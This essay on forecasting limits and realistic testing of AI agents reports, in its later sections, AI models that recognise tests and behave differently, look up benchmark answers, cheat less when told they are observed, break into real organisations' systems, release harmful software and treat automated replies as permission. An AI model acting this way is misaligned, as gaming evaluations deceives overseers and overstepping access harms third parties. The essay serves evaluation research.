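The urn is unpredictable but not chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small disturbance grows whenever it occurs. In the urn, changing the colour of the first added ball moves the expected final share of red from two-thirds to one-third, but changing the thousandth moves it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so forecasts improve as the process goes on. A simulator with the right rule would also produce final shares with the right frequencies, though it couldn't predict which colour will end up in the majority.

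An agent can do well in such a market without predicting the hits. A shop manager can order ten copies of each album, see what sells, and reorder the popular ones. This is closed-loop control, and it works because early sales contain information about later ones. A manager who has to order a year's stock in advance can't use that information.

Travis Martin and colleagues tried to measure how much of this unpredictability better data could remove. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), they predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Let S be a post's eventual reach and X everything known before its release. The largest share of the variation in S that any forecast can explain is

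R² = 1 − E[Var(S | X)]/Var(S)

The numerator is the variance in reach among posts that look identical beforehand. If reach has a variance of 100 across all posts and 60 among posts that look identical, no forecast based on X can explain more than 40 per cent of the variance.

Martin and his colleagues had very detailed data on users, content and past posts, but their best model explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. Another model might do better, particularly now that language models can judge what a post says. To estimate how much better, they also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network where they knew all the rules. Predictions could be much more accurate there, but only if they knew each post's quality almost perfectly and the posts were very similar. Slight uncertainty about quality sharply lowered the limit on accuracy. They concluded that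 the real limit was probably not far above what they had achieved. This is plausible, but it depends on how closely the simulation matches the way real posts spread.

### Chaos, missing facts and people who adapt

All of this evidence can be explained without chaos, and researchers have rarely demonstrated chaos in a social system. To measure a Lyapunov exponent from records, they need to find times when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its later courses separated. A weather station's records may include a few such times, but an economy almost never returns to the same state. Random shocks can also separate two similar periods, which makes chaos hard to distinguish from noise. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists searched for chaos in stock prices and other records. They found patterns that simple linear models don't capture but little convincing evidence of chaos,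 though their tests could easily have missed it.

Missing information is a better-supported explanation. It accounts for most of the error in the simulated shop, where supplying real search results nearly closed the gap. More data can provide information like this, but not facts that people hide, such as a seller's lowest price.

Simulated customers fail for another reason: their rules of behaviour are wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of real conversations to improve the simulated customers and a separate set to test them. The four models in their study that developers had trained specifically to imitate people did not close the gap with real customers, partly because they were bad at following the instructions for each role.

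Adaptation is harder to handle, because the agent's own behaviour can make good data out of date. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks, such as proposing onion contracts. A simulator built from the first phase would have included many customers who wanted discounts, but nobody proposing such contracts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data can similarly break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response.

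Simulated people can adapt, but they adapt as language models do, in pursuit of goals that developers set. Competing agents in Vending-Bench responded to one another's prices, and the designer in *SPADE* responds to the agent's progress. A simulated customer whose goal is to buy a drink has no reason to trick the agent selling it, whereas the staff who tried to trick Claudius did it for fun. When Claudius held a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg".

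Separating these causes from luck requires repeated runs. Salganik and his co-authors could measure how much a song's success depended on chance because they had eight worlds to compare. Andon Labs can run an agent through the same simulated year five times and see how much the final balance varies. Its shop in San Francisco has run only once, so nobody knows how much of the $40,000 another manager would have lost.

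## When the agent can tell a test from the world, and when it cannot

A simulated customer who volunteers an order number in the first message makes a test easier, and may also reveal that it is a test. The program that steered Loon's balloons could not have used such a clue, because nothing in its training had taught it what a test was. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers test AI, and they do much of their practice in artificial environments. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If a model acts differently once it recognizes a test, the results may not show how it will behave in real use.

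### Realism as the agent sees it

A test of a capable agent has to be realistic to the agent, meaning that nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the test from real use. This is different from trajectory, statistical or decision accuracy. Suppose a team simulates a bank's help desk and matches the real frequency of every kind of complaint, but all the customers' email addresses end in "example.com". The simulation is statistically accurate, but the agent can tell from the first message that it is being tested. A much cruder test, such as one question copied from a real user with no simulated bank, might contain no such cue.

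An agent can suspect that it is being tested even when its environment is real. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure facts on the web. The model searched the real web, so the environment had no simulation error. But according to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, the model found the question unusually specific, suspected that it came from a benchmark, worked out which one and looked up the answers.

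Chaos rarely reveals a simulation to an agent inside it. A simulated storm diverges from the real one within a couple of weeks, but the agent can't compare the two unless it can look up the weather. Contradictions are easier to spot, such as a cancelled order that turns up in the next day's deliveries. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists cues OpenAI has identified, including inconsistent outputs from software tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. OpenAI also says that each generation of models detects more, so a new generation may recognise an environment as artificial when the previous one didn't. A simulator for a robot arm doesn't go out of date in this way, because the friction on a table doesn't depend on which policy controls the arm.

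Removing the cues is difficult. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Why longer tests are harder to disguise

The chance of at least one obvious inconsistency, like that of a harmful error, grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an obvious inconsistency, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over ten steps, 63 per cent over 100 and 99 per cent over 500.

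Weak cues also add up. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 against being in a test, then meets ten slightly odd details, each twice as likely in a test as in real use. If the details are independent, together they multiply the odds of a test by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the agent should now think it is about ten times as likely to be in a test as in real use. Ordinary details would push the odds back down. Designers therefore need to make oddities about as common as they are in real use, not remove them all, since real use sometimes contains many.

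Short tests avoid much of this problem, but they can't show what an agent does after hours of failed attempts at a hard task.

### How often models notice

Most measurements of evaluation awareness rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness in this reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

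A year later, Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

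How often a model recognises a test depends heavily on the kind of test. In a simulation that OpenAI built from real programming work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

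A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The best classifier for each model scored a test prompt higher than a prompt from ordinary use more than 70 per cent of the time. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that they act on it.

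Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on their awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell whether to adjust the test results upwards or downwards.

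### What models do when they notice

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI's 2025 study found that models acted deceptively less often when researchers made them more aware that they were being tested, and more often when researchers made them less aware.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment used only one environment, and few tests are labelled so plainly.

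Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The test checked whether a model respected warnings, such as a message denying it access to a file. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

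The models' behaviour depended most on what they thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the environment did so only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

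It is risky to infer how a model will behave only from its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

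Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If developers achieved this, it would do no harm for a model to recognize a test, and even crude tests would be informative. But to confirm this, they would need to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

### Tests built from real work

OpenAI built its simulation for Astra from 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the replies from software tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's files. Because only the final turn is simulated, errors have little time to build up, as in the short branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues, and there is less time for cues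 that this is a test to appear.

To check the realism, the researchers showed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is a good score, though Astra might notice cues that Sol missed. The comparison could also understate the realism, because Sol saw both versions side by side and may have recognized differences in style between Astra and the models that did the original work.

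The simulation didn't eliminate awareness of being tested. The rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol in the same simulation, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. Some of the gap between Astra and the original work may come from the change of model, since other models produced the original work.

An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53 per cent. When the researchers excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57 per cent. Astra's stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. The simulation covers only the work of OpenAI's own staff, and customers may give Astra different tasks.

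Anthropic also builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, but it accepts that its models may still recognize tests more often than it can detect.

Another approach is to change the model instead of the test. Hua and colleagues, whom *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites, trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was, but developers checking a new model would not.

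### Mistaking the world for a test

Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real use show that models also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which this mistake had serious consequences. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of security tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the environments. In six runs, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company.

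Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning shows that it assumed a real company was the intended target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognized that the company's systems were real but did not stop. In two of those runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Early on, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" if so. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. The year was correct, but a model's training data end some time before its release, so the true date can look invented. Mythos 5 went on to release harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems, and it mistook the first signs of this for scripted events in the test.

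The third model, an internal research version, also treated real systems as part of the exercise at first. When it found that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the system was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were following instructions that contained a false statement. This is a reasonable defence of the research version, but a weaker one of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it believed. The company also warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models behave better.

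Realistic tests can make an agent more likely to mistake a real system for part of a test. Designers of security tests often add convincing details, so Anthropic points out that a target that looks real isn't clear evidence of a real one. As tests become more realistic, an agent is less able to tell from its surroundings whether it is in a test. Developers have to keep the agent inside the test themselves, by checking network connections before the test and monitoring it while it runs. Anthropic also thinks that a prompt listing the permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents.

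AISI had a similar incident in its own security tests, which involved seven models and 122 runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as saying it could not yet be certain to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### What a simulated rate of misconduct implies

AISI later tested Astra for this kind of behaviour in an environment where language models simulated every tool and website. Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off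 the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. To see why this matters, let b be the share of runs in which a model takes its surroundings to be simulated, s its rate of attack in those runs, and w its rate in the others. The test measures

bs + (1 − b)w

In real use, the rate per task is

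f [b′s + (1 − b′)w]

where f is how often a task creates this kind of temptation and b′ is how often the model mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

Suppose b is one half and f is 1 in 10,000. If Astra's beliefs make no difference, s and w are both 29.2 per cent, and without safeguards it would attack in about 29 of every million real tasks. If it attacks only when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, w is zero and s is 58.4 per cent. The real rate then depends on b′, how often Astra mistakes reality for a simulation. If b′ is zero, the rate is zero. If b′ is 10 per cent, which is within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found in real programming work, the rate is about six in a million. So Astra may still attack real systems even if it attacks only what it believes to be simulated, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

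The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's own account, gives a lower figure of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12 per cent, perhaps from an earlier round of testing. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission before acting and received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused, but many companies will run agents with nobody available to answer.

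Sol and Astra rank differently in different tests, so a comparison between models may be no safer than an absolute rate. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI designed a test in which models worked on extremely hard security problems with a forbidden shortcut available. Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none, whereas AISI found that Astra attacked more often than Sol. Both results could be right, because the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. A company choosing between the two models would need to know which kind of opportunity its own work is more likely to present.

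AISI based its test on attacks that models had already made on real software projects. It says evaluators also need to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent, open technical question.
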